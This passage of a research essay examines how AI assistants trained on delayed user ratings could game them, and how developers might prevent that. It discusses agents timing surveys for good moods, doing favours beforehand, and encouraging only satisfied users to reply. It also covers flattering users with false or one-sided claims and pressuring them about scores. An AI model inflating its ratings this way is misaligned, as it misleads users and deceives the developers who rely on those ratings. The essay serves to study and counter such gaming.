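Asking also reduced the number of unprompted reviews by 15.5%, and Wang argues that this wasn't just people using the emailed link instead. Seeing a hotel collect reviews seems to have made regular reviewers less willing to volunteer them. The loss matters because unprompted reviews tended to discuss things like internet speed, parking and breakfast, while the solicited ones were 16.9% shorter and full of general praise. If users of an AI assistant react similarly, a developer that sends frequent survey requests could lose some of its most useful complaints.

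### When it asks

Delaying the request for everyone by the same number of days seems to have little effect on the average rating. *Wait Just a Minute* (Jung, Ryu and colleagues, 2024) describes two experiments with South Korean online marketplaces, one for tours and activities (8,123 customers) and one for clothes (291,954 customers). The researchers randomly chose who got a reminder to post a review, at intervals from about a day to two weeks after the experience. In the clothes experiment, an early reminder slightly lowered the share of customers who posted a review, from 7.78% to 7.31%, while a reminder after 14 days raised it from 1.32% to 2.16%. *When to Ask Customers for Feedback* (2023), an earlier summary by the same team, reports that the timing of reminders had a negligible effect on the ratings themselves.

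That is reassuring about a fixed delay of a week or two, though nobody in these experiments timed the survey for each customer. An assistant that talks to the Spanish learner every day can do that. Suppose her lessons go well on half of days, and she gives four stars on a good day and three on a bad one. Surveys sent on random days would average 3.5 stars, while those sent an hour after a good lesson would average 4.

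The day of the week also makes a small difference to ratings. In *The Weekend Effect in Online Reviews*, Bayerl, Schoenmueller and colleagues (2025) analysed about 400 million reviews on 33 platforms and found that weekend ratings were 0.04 stars lower on average. Most of this seems to come from different people writing at weekends. People who reviewed only at weekends gave ratings about 0.05 stars lower than people who reviewed only on weekdays, while people who did both rated about 0.03 stars lower at weekends. On kununu, a site where employees rate their employers, the gap between weekday-only and weekend-only reviewers was 0.35 stars.

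Bayerl and colleagues also found that requests sent at weekends collect more negative reviews, and they advise businesses to ask only on weekdays. Review platform staff they surveyed before the analysis had expected weekend reviews to be more positive. Training an agent on ratings would favour asking on the days that bring higher ratings, even if people expected other days to do better. The best day may also vary with the setting. *Student evaluations of teaching and the development of a comprehensive measure*, which reviews research on medical schools, notes that students often give higher scores when they fill in the form at the end of the week.

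### What happens just before

Hessler, Pöpping and colleagues (2018), in *Availability of cookies during an academic course session affects evaluation of teaching*, randomly divided 118 medical students into 20 groups for an emergency medicine course. Ten of the groups had 500 grams of chocolate cookies to share during a session. All the groups had the same teachers, content and material. After the course, 112 students completed a 38-question form.

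| | Cookies | No cookies | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score for the teachers | 113.4 | 109.2 | 0.68 |
| Score for the course material | 10.1 | 8.4 | 0.66 |
| Total score | 224.5 | 217.2 | 0.51 |

Students given cookies scored the course material about 20% higher, though the cookies can't have improved it. The cookies may have made the session more pleasant, and perhaps contented students made the teachers more cheerful. The trial is fairly small. Its 112 students were in 20 groups, and because students in the same group shared whatever else happened in that room, they are weaker evidence than 112 separate students would be. The trial also doesn't show how long the effect lasts.

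An AI assistant could find the learner a discount on a train ticket an hour before the survey. The discount is a real benefit and should get some credit, but it could also raise her rating of last month's language course, as the cookies raised scores for the course material. The peak-end rule is another reason to expect such a favour to raise the rating.

Ratings may depend on who pays for the review. *More Reviews May Not Help* (Fradkin and Holtz, 2021) cites earlier work suggesting that buyers may leave a better review in return when the seller pays them for it. In the paper's own experiment, Airbnb offered guests a $25 coupon for reviewing a host's property, and the average rating fell slightly. The coupon came from Airbnb, so guests had no reason to thank the host for it.

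### How it words the question

In *Mere Measurement "Plus"* (Bone, Lemon and colleagues, 2016), a chain of portrait studios spent three months opening its telephone survey of 7,260 customers by asking what had gone well during their visit. Another 14,468 customers got the same survey without that question. Over the next year, customers who were asked the opening question spent an average of $143.16 at the studios, compared with $132.25 for the others.

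But their ratings hardly differed. Of ten average scores on a five-point scale, nine differed by at most 0.04 between the two groups, and the tenth was 0.16 higher among customers who had started with praise. Most of the scores were already around 4.5, which left little room for a rise.

The second experiment by Bone and colleagues is closer to a delayed rating, because a software company sent its survey 18 days after people had downloaded a free trial. The survey first asked about half of the respondents what they had particularly liked. Everyone then answered questions on scales from 0 to 10.

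| Question | Praise first (96 people) | No praise question (90 people) |
|---|---|---|
| How likely they were to buy the software | 6.19 | 4.93 |
| How likely they were to recommend it | 7.67 | 6.64 |
| Whether they would defend it against criticism | 7.01 | 6.44 |
| Whether they would go out of their way to support the company | 6.30 | 5.32 |

Asking one extra question raised the recommendation score by one point, but each group had fewer than 100 people, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The people who were asked the extra question also spent more on average over the following 30 days, $8.85 compared with $6.66.

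Developers can't confirm that users are better off just by checking whether higher ratings come with more return visits, because a survey question can also change behaviour. In these experiments, the opening question raised spending although the portraits and the software were the same for both groups. Bone and colleagues warn that an ambitious executive could quietly add such a question and take credit for the improvement. An agent that words its own survey could get the same undeserved credit in training.

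Less obvious changes to a form can also affect ratings. People tend to give a mediocre restaurant a higher overall rating when the form also asks about the food and the service separately, apparently because they can complain in the separate ratings and don't want to repeat the complaint in the overall score. Such changes are hard to police because asking about each part of an experience looks like careful survey design.

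### Most people don't answer

Collecting more ratings reduces random error but does not change the covariance term, so it would not remove these effects. In practice, most users never give a rating.

Higley, Burke and colleagues (2025), in *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us*, describe running POPROX, a personalised daily news email that went live in January 2025. They wanted to survey readers because many read only the headlines, so clicks are a poor measure of their satisfaction. The team kept the weekly surveys short, asking one question per thing they wanted to measure, and spread the topics over a five-week cycle. Readers had agreed to take part in research but were unpaid, and the surveys got "very low engagement". The team is considering paying people to answer.

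The software company's survey also drew few responses, with only 186 of the 8,384 people who opened the invitation (2.2%) taking it. Few users volunteer feedback to chatbots either. Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback by Design*, cite an analysis of about a million ChatGPT conversations in which roughly 4% contained any feedback, much of it as vague as "wrong". They suggest that people give detailed feedback only when they expect it to be worth the effort.

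With so few replies, an agent can change the average by persuading a small number of people. Suppose 3% of successful users and 3% of unsuccessful users reply to a survey, so the average is accurate. If the agent encourages its successful users to reply and their response rate rises to 6%, the average in the Spanish test example rises from 3.5 to about 3.9, even though only two in every hundred users behaved differently.

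### Who does the asking now

With chatbots, the interface usually determines who is asked for a rating and when. The model didn't choose whom to ask with ChatGPT's thumbs buttons or the hearts on Meta's chatbot, but it could still encourage a click, as Meta's model did with its affectionate goodbyes. An agent with access to a user's email and calendar has many more ways to ask, and much more information about when she is in a good mood.

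Businesses have already tried most of these tricks, and some rules limit them. One common trick, review gating, is to find out privately which customers are happy and invite only those to post a review. The US Federal Trade Commission advises marketers not to ask for reviews only from people they expect to be positive. Google tells Android developers in its guidelines not to ask users whether they like an app before showing them the rating prompt. Apple requires iPhone apps to use its standard prompt, which each user can see at most three times a year, but developers can choose when to request it, so a game can ask right after the player wins.

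These rules mainly protect people who read published reviews. A private score that a developer uses for training has no such readers, so the rules probably don't cover it. The developer still has its own reason to follow them, because the score would otherwise mislead it.

### Taking the request away from the agent

The easiest remedy is to have separate software pick the users and dates at random before the agent starts work, and to hide those choices from the agent. In *Understanding and overcoming biases in online review systems*, Askalidis, Kim and Malthouse (2017) propose something similar for online shops, which would email a random sample of buyers and not show them other people's reviews while they write.

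Random dates also make last-minute favours less useful. Suppose a warm message lifts a user's rating for one day. If the agent knows that the survey comes on day 30, it only needs to send one message that day. If the survey comes on a random day between day 30 and day 59, one message has a 1-in-30 chance of landing on the right day. To be sure, the agent would have to send a message every day for 30 days, which many users would find strange. Random dates don't prevent influence that lasts for weeks, and they don't make anyone reply to the survey.

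A developer that lets the agent choose whom to survey can at least audit its choices. In the Spanish test example, 82% of the people who got the survey had passed (54 of 66), compared with 60% of all users. This comparison requires only a record of who was asked and who passed. It works for tests, refunds and deliveries, but much less well for advice about a marriage, where the outcome is harder to record.

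If a third party sends the survey, the agent doesn't control the wording, and users may be franker than they would be with an assistant they talk to every day. The agent can still influence their answers beforehand, for example by saying, "You'll get a survey next week, and anything below five stars counts as a failure." The third party also needs some independence from the developer, which may prefer high ratings to accurate ones.

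A quiet period would stop the agent from contacting the user for a period such as a week before the survey. This should remove the effect of a present or compliment that wears off in a few days, but not false memories as lasting as those in the robbery-video experiment. A learner who needs help with her homework shouldn't have to wait until after the survey, so the developer could let the agent answer her but not start conversations. An assistant she talks to every day would still have many chances to influence her, and one that normally sends reminders might get a lower rating because the reminders stopped.

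None of this deals with users who ignore the survey, so the developer also has to follow up with them. The Airbnb experiment measured the effect of offering a modest payment. Between 2014 and 2016, Airbnb emailed guests who had stayed at properties with no reviews and hadn't written one after about eight or nine days. Guests of about half the properties got an ordinary reminder, and the rest were also offered the coupon. The coupon raised the share of stays with a review from 24% to 37% and lowered the average rating from 4.48 to 4.41. If it didn't affect people who would have written a review anyway, the additional reviews must have averaged about 4.3, which suggests that the guests who reviewed only because of the coupon were a little less happy with their stays.

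Stays that went unreviewed despite the coupon were more likely to have led to a complaint to customer service than the reviewed ones. Fradkin and Holtz conclude that many of the worse stays were still missing. The ratings alone can't show how much this matters. If 37% of guests give an average of 4.41 and the other 63% could have given anything from one star to five, the average over everyone could be as low as

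$$0.37\times 4.41+0.63\times 1\approx 2.3,$$

or as high as 4.8. The true figure is surely nowhere near either end, but it takes some information about the silent guests to say so.

A better use of the same money is to pick a few of the silent users at random and try very hard to reach them. Take the hundred Spanish learners from the beginning, of whom forty replied and remembered an average gain of 18 points, while the sixty who didn't reply would have reported 13. The developer could choose 15 of the sixty by lot, phone them, and pay them well for ten minutes of their time. If nearly all of them answer, their average should be somewhere near 13, and the developer can let it stand for the whole sixty:

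$$0.4\times 18+0.6\times 13=15$$

This removes the three points of error that came from who replied, but not the three that came from memory. With only 15 people the estimate would be rough, but a developer with thousands of users could phone a few hundred.

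## Whether delay makes ratings harder or easier to game

Suppose every user will reply whenever a developer asks for a rating. Waiting to ask makes the rating harder to game only if what users learn on their own outweighs what they forget and what the agent tells them in the meantime.

### A model with a visible share

A simple model makes this trade-off easier to see. It is an illustration with invented numbers. Let $B$ be the actual benefit of some advice, $C$ the benefit that the agent claims, and $v$ the visible share, which is the part of the outcome that the user can observe for herself. She goes by what she sees for that part and believes the agent about the rest, so her rating is

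$$R = vB+(1-v)C.$$

Honest advice has a benefit of 0.5 and the agent claims 0.5, so it gets 0.5 whatever the visible share. Flattering advice leaves the user slightly worse off, with a benefit of −0.2, but the agent claims 1.0. Its rating is

$$-0.2v+1.0(1-v)=1-1.2v,$$

which is higher than 0.5 whenever $v$ is below $0.5/1.2$, or about 0.42.

On day 1 the user can see almost none of the outcome, so flattery scores 1.0 and honesty scores 0.5. If she can see 60% of the outcome by day 30, flattery's score drops to 0.28 and training favours honesty. If she can see only 30%, flattery scores 0.64. The delay has removed most of flattery's lead, but training would still favour it.

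The model assumes that the user still believes the agent about the unseen part after the visible part disappoints her. If the disappointment makes her halve the agent's claims, flattery gets $0.5-0.7v$, which is below 0.5 whenever she can see any of the result. Catching the agent in one exaggeration could therefore matter more than seeing most of the result.

However, the model holds the agent's claims fixed, while an agent that stays in touch with the user can add to them. If the claimed benefit grows from 1.0 to 1.5, flattery earns the higher rating as long as the visible share is below about 0.59.

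### Approval before and after users act

Some evidence on visible and invisible results comes from people who rated a chatbot after acting on what it told them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, for signs that it could disempower its users. They looked for three problems. Claude might distort a user's beliefs, for example by confirming that she is the target of a conspiracy. The user might hand over a value judgement, by asking Claude who is in the wrong and accepting its verdict, or a personal action, for example by sending her boyfriend a message that Claude wrote. In 1.5 million conversations from December 2025, severe forms of each problem occurred in fewer than one in a thousand.

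Sharma and colleagues studied approval in a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with a moderate or severe potential for any of the three problems got a higher share of thumbs up than average. Approval fell below average when the text contained signs that users had already acted on distorted values or scripted actions, but stayed above average when it contained signs that they had adopted false beliefs.

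This is roughly what the model predicts. A user who sends a scripted message and gets blocked can see the result whatever Claude says about it, so the visible share is large. But someone who has come to believe that her neighbours are spying on her has no such result to check. If she asks Claude about each new noise and it agrees with her, its agreement looks like further evidence. Delaying her rating by a month would not help, and she might be even more grateful by then.

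Part of the pattern comes from the definitions, though. The classifier recognised distorted values and actions partly by expressions of regret, such as "it wasn't me", and someone who has just written that is unlikely to click thumbs up. It recognised false beliefs by remarks such as "you've opened my eyes", which suggest satisfaction. The analysis also misses people who sent a scripted message and regretted it without telling Claude. It therefore shows that users who regret following a chatbot often rate it poorly, but it can't show how common such regret is among users who follow one.

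Another limit of the sample is that people tend to rate conversations that stand out as very good or very bad, as Anthropic notes in its summary of the research. Each rating also applied to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a different answer. The result for value judgements probably rests on few cases, since the researchers found no example of a user acting on one in the 1.5 million conversations.

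The classifier was itself a version of Claude. More than 95% of its ratings fell within one level of a human's on a scale of none, mild, moderate and severe. But a one-level error between mild and moderate is enough to put a conversation in the wrong group.

High approval also doesn't have to carry over into training. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, a program that scores answers during training, which Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless ones. They used it to pick the highest-scoring of up to 32 answers to each of 360 prompts designed to tempt a chatbot into disempowering replies. This did not change the share of disempowering replies much, whereas selecting by users' raw thumbs ratings might increase it.

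### Asking two or three weeks later

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) came closer to a true delayed rating. In this randomised trial, 2,302 people in the UK talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, the researchers asked whether people had followed the advice and whether it had made them feel better. About 95% of participants came back, so missing replies could have skewed the results only slightly.

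Of the people who had discussed a problem, 75.6% said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% of the hobby group. In both groups, people who had followed the advice rated its value about one point higher on a five-point scale than those who hadn't. A combined score from ten questionnaires on mood, sleep, health and similar things showed no lasting gain from personal advice over a chat about hobbies. A developer who saw only what the first group said about the advice might still conclude that GPT-4o was good at solving people's problems.

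People who followed the advice did report a larger improvement in well-being than those who didn't, again in both groups. Luettgau and colleagues caution that people ready to change their lives may be more likely both to follow advice and to feel better. Some participants may also have told the researchers what they thought the study was looking for. Nobody checked whether participants had really followed the advice.

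For training, however, it matters more whether better advice gets higher ratings, and here the trial is mildly encouraging. Neither the delayed ratings nor well-being at the follow-up differed between the personal-advice and hobby groups. When GPT-4o had people's personal details, those who followed its advice rated it about 0.2 points higher than followers who got impersonal advice. Well-being at the follow-up was also slightly better in the personalised groups. In both comparisons the ratings agreed with the questionnaires, even though followers gave the chatbot too much credit in every group.

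The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same people filled in the ratings and the questionnaires in one sitting, and a good mood could raise both. The researchers also didn't include a version of GPT-4o designed to flatter. In an exploratory analysis, people were more likely to follow the advice when the conversation contained more flattery, but this was only a correlation.

The trial also suited the hindsight view, because people had one conversation with the chatbot and the researchers asked the questions. Most assistants talk to their users again before a survey arrives. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people discussed relationships with a chatbot on five consecutive days. Some of the chatbots had summaries of earlier conversations or a profile of the user, and others had neither. Changes in how competent and useful people found the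 AI, and how close they felt to it, depended more on repeated contact than on personalisation. Contact may therefore shift a rating even when the agent has no information about the user. But everyone in the study talked to a chatbot every day, so it can't show how opinions would have changed if the contact had stopped after the first conversation.

### Memories that become more flattering

An agent can benefit from what a user forgets even if it never contacts her again. *Self-Confidence and Motivated Memory Loss* (Roy-Chowdhury, 2024) uses interviews, mostly from the late 1980s, in which pupils in Baltimore recalled their latest maths grade. The grade was about two months old in the spring interviews and four to five months old in the autumn ones, though another passage of the paper puts the delays at just over one month and more than three. School records showed the real grades.

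Among pupils with one of the two middle grades, who could err in either direction, 76% remembered correctly in spring and 48% in autumn. In nearly all the additional mistakes, pupils remembered a higher grade than they had received. On a scale from 1 to 4, the average remembered grade was 0.3 too high in every spring survey and 0.5 or 0.6 too high in the autumn ones. Roy-Chowdhury argues that pupils deliberately exaggerating to the interviewer wouldn't explain why the errors grew with the delay. However, the autumn surveys also came after a summer holiday, so the length of the delay wasn't the only difference between the seasons.

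Pupils were more likely to misremember bad grades than good ones. The same pupil was 52 percentage points more likely to misremember the lowest grade than the highest. This kind of forgetting narrows the remembered gap between advice that worked and advice that didn't, so later ratings distinguish between them less well.

*The Dynamics of Motivated Beliefs* (Zimmermann, 2019) found a similar change within a month. Students in Bonn took an IQ test and then learned whether they had ranked above or below three people from their group of ten. The three were picked at random, so students with the same rank could get good or bad news.

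| | Right after the news | One month later |
|---|---|---|
| Good news raised students' estimated chance of being in the top half by | 10.8 points | 11.1 points |
| Bad news lowered it by | 14.2 points | 3.8 points |

The two columns come from different students. In another group, about 91% of those who got good news recalled it correctly after a month, compared with 50% of those who got bad news. All but one student in that group had remembered the news 20 minutes after hearing it, so they had taken it in.

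The students had some control over their forgetting. Bad news had a larger effect on later beliefs when Zimmermann told students in advance that they would have to estimate their rank in a month and could earn money for accuracy. Offering more money at the end also improved recall. A developer could tell the Spanish learner on day 1 that on day 30 it will ask about her results. But it can pay her for accuracy only if it has something to check her answer against, such as her test scores.

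A customer has no reason to forget that a chatbot recommended a television without 8K, because that reflects badly on the chatbot, whereas grades and IQ scores reflect on the person who gets them. Forgetting should be a larger problem when the failure of the advice looks like the user's own, as with a diet, a language course or a job search.

### A visible share that rises and falls

Results arrive over time and memories of them fade, so the visible share can rise and then fall again. Suppose that a share $1-e^{-t/20}$ of the results has appeared by day $t$, and that the user still remembers a share $e^{-t/100}$ of those accurately. She relies on the agent's claims for everything else. Then

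$$v(t)=\left(1-e^{-t/20}\right)e^{-t/100}.$$

With the same two kinds of advice as before, honesty always gets 0.5, and flattery does as follows:

| Day of the rating | Visible share | Rating for flattery |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.94 |
| 7 | 0.28 | 0.67 |
| 30 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| 90 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| 180 | 0.17 | 0.80 |

Flattery earns the higher rating until about day 13, the lower one until about day 86, and the higher one again after that. These dates depend on the invented rates, and the middle period would last longer for someone who forgets more slowly. A longer delay isn't always safer, as was also true of the training horizons that Carroll and colleagues studied.

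Some benefits appear later than any survey is likely to be sent. Carrell and West (2010), in *Does Professor Quality Matter?*, studied the US Air Force Academy, where the registrar assigns students to calculus professors at random. The professors used the same syllabus and exams and marked the exams jointly, so a lenient professor couldn't raise students' scores. All the students then had to take more advanced courses that built on calculus, so the researchers could measure how well each professor had prepared them.

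Professors with better student evaluations tended to have students who did better in calculus (a correlation of 0.36) but worse in the later courses (−0.31). The professor whose students did worst later ranked sixth in the evaluations. One possible explanation is that some professors taught more narrowly for the exam, which all of them saw in advance.

These effects are modest. A professor one standard deviation better than average at preparing students raised their later scores by only about 5% of a standard deviation. An earlier version by Carrell and West that covered more subjects found only that evaluations predicted later achievement poorly.

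Students usually evaluate a course near its end, after more weeks of experience than our Spanish learner has on day 30. The extra time didn't help, because the results that mattered would appear only in later courses. Even the calculus exam was a misleading measure of benefit. The study didn't include a second survey a year later. One might have worked, but only if students struggling with aeronautical engineering could trace the trouble to their calculus professor.

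### When waiting helps and when it hurts

Delay is most likely to make ratings harder to game when users can see the outcome, the agent has no contact with them in the interval, and someone else asks for the rating. The 200-person shopping study by Liang and colleagues met all three conditions. In ordinary use, tasks such as getting a refund or booking a plane ticket can meet them too. For a language course, showing the user her test scores before asking for a rating would make more of the outcome visible. Hindsight simulation tries to do the same for results that haven't arrived yet.

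The model implies that if the agent's claims stay the same, a later rating is never easier to game than one given on day 1, when the user could see none of the outcome. At most, forgetting erases what she gained by waiting. A later rating is easier to game only if something in the meantime raises her opinion of the part of the outcome she can't see. For example, if she can see 20% of the outcome, the claimed benefit has to grow from 1.0 to more than 1.3 before flattery works better on day 30 than it did on day 1.

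An agent in regular contact with users has many chances to bring about that growth. Users can also bring it about themselves, as the students on Conway and Ross's study-skills course did when they remembered their old skills as worse than they were.

A three-month job search with an AI coach has nearly all the conditions that make delaying the rating harmful. Employers reject the user without giving reasons, so she can't tell whether the coach's advice was at fault, and the coach can offer its own explanation each time. She would probably like to forget most of the rejections. If the coach also chooses when to ask for a rating, it can wait until the week she gets an interview.

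### Testing the model

Researchers could find out which of these effects is largest by comparing two scripted advisers. One would recommend a demanding Spanish course and predict its results accurately. The other would recommend an easier course and promise more than it delivers. Language tests at the start and end would measure how much people learned. An independent survey company would collect one rating from each person, because an early rating can influence a later one. Chance would decide which adviser each person gets and which of five schedules she follows:

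| When people rate the advice | Contact after day 1 | Prediction for flattery's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | None | Large |
| Day 30 | None | Smaller, or reversed |
| Day 30 | Weekly messages from the adviser | Larger than with no contact |
| Day 30, after seeing their test scores | None | Reversed |
| Day 180 | None | Larger than on day 30, if forgetting matters |

If ratings vary by about one star from person to person, 350 people in each of the ten groups would usually be enough to detect a change of 0.3 stars in flattery's lead between two schedules. Comparing the silent month with the month of messages would test the main disagreement between the hindsight and influence views.

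The experiment wouldn't show whether training on day-30 ratings leads an agent to flatter, because the researchers would have written the flattery. But it could prove the model wrong if people who had just seen their test scores still rated the flattering adviser higher. Those people would be rewarding something other than the Spanish they had learned, and showing people more of the outcome wouldn't fix the ratings.

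## Where helpful reframing ends and manipulation begins

A learner who fails a Spanish test may decide that she has no gift for languages. A good teacher might point out that she failed only the listening part and that her grammar was fine. The learner will probably then remember the experience less bitterly, and few people would say the teacher did anything wrong. Similarly, an agent doesn't harm a user just by changing how she sees her past.

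Therapists use reframing deliberately. In cognitive reappraisal, a person changes how she feels about an event by changing how she interprets it. If a patient is sure her friends left early because she bored them, a therapist might ask what else could explain it, such as their having to catch the last train. The patient keeps the facts she had, sometimes adds a few she had overlooked, and interprets them differently.

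There is good evidence that reframing helps. *Dealing with Feeling* (Webb, Miles and Sheeran, 2012) combined 306 experimental comparisons of ways to manage emotions. Reinterpreting the upsetting event, or reappraisal, improved people's emotional state by about 0.36 standard deviations, while trying not to think about it didn't help. Cuijpers and colleagues (2023) reviewed 409 trials of cognitive behaviour therapy for depression, in which reappraisal is a central technique. Patients did about 0.8 standard deviations better than control groups, many of which got only their usual care or a place on a waiting list. The therapy has other parts too, so reappraisal can't explain all of this benefit.

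Reappraisal isn't always the right response. Troy, Shallcross and Mauss (2013) found that people who were good at it were less depressed than others when their stress came from things they couldn't control, but more depressed when it came from things they could control. This is only a correlation, but it makes sense, because a learner who can still change courses may be better off staying annoyed enough to switch.

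Even good reappraisal makes a delayed rating a less reliable measure of the agent's earlier advice. Suppose an agent recommends a course that teaches the learner nothing, and a kind conversation on day 29 raises her rating of it from two stars to four. The conversation helped her and deserves credit for that, but training on the four-star rating would also reinforce the bad recommendation.

### What counts as manipulation

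The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) reviews several attempts to define manipulation, and philosophers have found counterexamples to most of them.

One definition of manipulation is influence that bypasses reason, as subliminal advertising would if it worked as well as people imagine. Taken literally, this excludes guilt trips and exaggerated promises, which are standard examples of manipulation, because their targets still think about what to do. Widening the definition to any non-rational influence would wrongly include dressing up for a job interview. Later versions focus on damage to reasoning. Moti Gorin describes manipulation as influence that deliberately fails to track reasons, and Massimo Renzo as intentionally exploiting people's ability to act on reasons so that they exercise it badly. These versions still need to specify which reasons matter,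 since a person's moral reasons, her interests and her own view of her interests can all differ.

*Manipulative Actions* (Noggle, 1996) defines manipulation as trying to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of certain ideals. A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation, and attention if it goes to something that matters little for the choice at hand. Anne Barnhill's version adds that the result is typically not in the person's interest.

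Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which the target isn't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. This definition fits misdirection well but not nagging, which is obvious to its target. Radim Belohrad requires only that the manipulator's real intentions be hidden, but that doesn't cover a teenager nagging for a phone either.

Michael Klenk focuses instead on the manipulator's attitude. On his account, a manipulator does not care whether the method of influence reveals any reasons to the target. A salesman who says whatever closes the sale is manipulating his customers, even when what he says is true.

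### Three messages before a survey

Suppose the assistant can send the Spanish learner one of three messages on day 30, after her last lesson and her second test but before the survey.

The first message is a true reminder for a learner whose test score has risen but who feels that she has learned nothing. The assistant points out that she couldn't order a coffee on day 1 and ordered a whole meal yesterday. The other two messages are for a learner whose score hasn't moved. In the comforting one, the assistant truthfully tells her that she turned up thirty days in a row and learned that she studies best in the morning, but it leaves out the score. In the false one, it tells her that the course worked.

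| Manipulation as | True reminder | One-sided comfort | False claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bypassing reason | No | No | No |
| Subverting reason | No | Yes, if it hides a reason to act | Yes |
| Causing faulty beliefs or emotions | No | Depends on her situation | Yes |
| Hidden influence | Only if its purpose is hidden | Probably | Yes, unless she can easily check |
| Indifference to reasons | Possibly | Probably | Yes |

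The false claim works through her reasoning rather than bypassing it. If she believes the course worked, she sensibly concludes that the advice was good. The influence may not even count as hidden if she can check her scores with one tap.

On Noggle's account, whether the comforting message is manipulative depends on the learner's situation. If she is about to pay for the second half of the same course, she should be focusing on the score, and the message distracts her from it. If she is lying awake feeling stupid, her shame may not suit the situation, and the message corrects it.

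Even the true reminder could count as manipulation on Klenk's account if an agent trained on ratings sends it only because such messages have been followed by high ratings. That seems harsh on the message, since it is accurate and leaves the user better informed. But it is a fair criticism of the agent, which would have sent something false if that had scored better.

Several of these accounts also require an intention, and it is unclear whether an AI agent has any. Gorin writes of deliberate failure, Renzo of intentional interference and Noggle of an attempt. If the agent sends the learner a false message merely because training reinforced similar ones, it might not be manipulating her by these accounts, even though she is just as wrong about her Spanish. Klenk's account is easier to apply because the carelessness could be the developer's. A developer that rewards high ratings and never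 checks what raised them disregards whether the messages give users any reasons.

Some manipulation involves no deception. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a doctor who makes clear he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. An assistant that tells users a four-star rating will count against it puts similar pressure on them, even if the statement is true.

A good result doesn't make manipulation acceptable, either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a woman who has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and whose friend manipulates her into staying away. Most people would forgive the friend but still think it better if he had found an honest way to persuade her. Likewise, if an assistant can console the learner while telling her the score, it should do that instead of sending the comforting message.

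Shlomo Cohen argues that manipulation has no sharp border, and Barnhill argues that asking which feature of an influence is objectionable is often more useful than asking whether it counts as manipulation. Developers can follow Barnhill's advice because they need a test they can run on an agent's messages more than they need a definition.

### Whether the message is accurate

Checking each statement against the log would catch the false message and pass the true reminder. It would also pass the comforting message, along with any other selective summary made up only of true statements.

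A stricter check is whether the message makes the user's beliefs more accurate. The developer could ask some learners, before and after they read the message, to estimate how many points they gained on the test. If a learner gained nothing and her estimate rises from 2 points to 7, the message misled her, even if every sentence in it was true.

Therapists and friends often help with questions that have no right answer, though, and a log can't settle whether a hard month was "a failure" or "a start". Even for plain facts, wording can matter. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose an operation when it is described as having a 90% survival rate than when it is described as having a 10% fatality rate, and a surgeon has to put it one way or the other. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, having to choose a framing doesn't make every framing acceptable,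 just as passengers in a crowded train can't avoid bumping into each other but aren't entitled to bump a rival out of the door.

### Telling users what the agent is trying to do

Disclosure is the obvious remedy if the problem is hidden influence. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested disclosure on 1,500 adults in the UK. Each person gave an opinion on one of 60 policy issues before and after exchanging a few messages with a chatbot that argued for one side. The chatbot had instructions to persuade with facts and evidence, without revealing that it was trying to persuade.

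A third of the participants got no disclosure. Another third saw a prominent label saying the content was AI-generated. The rest saw the label plus the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to conceal its goal.

| Disclosure | Average shift towards the chatbot's side (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|
| None | 12.6 points |
| AI label | 13.1 points |
| AI label, intent and instructions | 6.3 points |

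The label made no meaningful difference, probably because people already knew they were talking to an AI. At least 98% of participants in every group knew this. Of those who saw no label, 29.5% remembered seeing one. Disclosing the intent and instructions cut the effect roughly in half. People who saw that disclosure also silently argued back more and rated the conversation as more manipulative.

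So an assistant that only reminds users it is an AI discloses very little. A more useful notice before a weekly summary would be "This assistant was trained to get high ratings from you, and it chose what to include." Going by this experiment, much of the influence might remain even with that notice.

It is also unclear whether halving the effect made anyone's opinion more accurate. The chatbot was supposed to use facts, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr measured how far people's opinions moved but not whether the change was justified. A notice like the one above could make the learner distrust the true reminder as much as the false claim. Each participant had only one short conversation, on issues chosen because earlier participants had been easy to persuade on them. The researchers expect that a disclosure's effect may wear off as people get used to it, which matters for an assistant that writes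 every week.

People who saw the intent disclosure rated the chatbot five points colder on a 100-point scale. If users react to assistants the same way, an agent trained on ratings would learn to leave such notices out. The developer would have to display them instead, as the researchers did. Their chatbot wasn't told which disclosure a participant had seen, so it couldn't adapt.

### Consent before and approval after

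Patients go to therapy to see things differently, which is largely why nobody objects when they do. A user could likewise tell her assistant on day 1 to keep her spirits up, whatever happens.

Permission to encourage a user is usually vague. A student who asks for encouragement hasn't agreed to be told that a useless course worked, or to have her survey answers influenced. She might welcome a flattering message on a bad evening and still want the developer to learn from her test scores.

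Early consent can conflict with what the user wants later. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any future request for junk food. Later she tells it to forget that and order her a burger. She can't change her mind if the assistant always follows her earlier request, but that request was pointless if it always follows her latest one.

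Asking for approval afterwards has a worse problem, because the assistant's influence can itself produce the approval. If the assistant only soothes Alice's worries about her health, she may sincerely approve, but that wouldn't show that the influence was acceptable. A delayed rating is also a form of approval afterwards, so this test would mostly repeat the measurement it is supposed to check.

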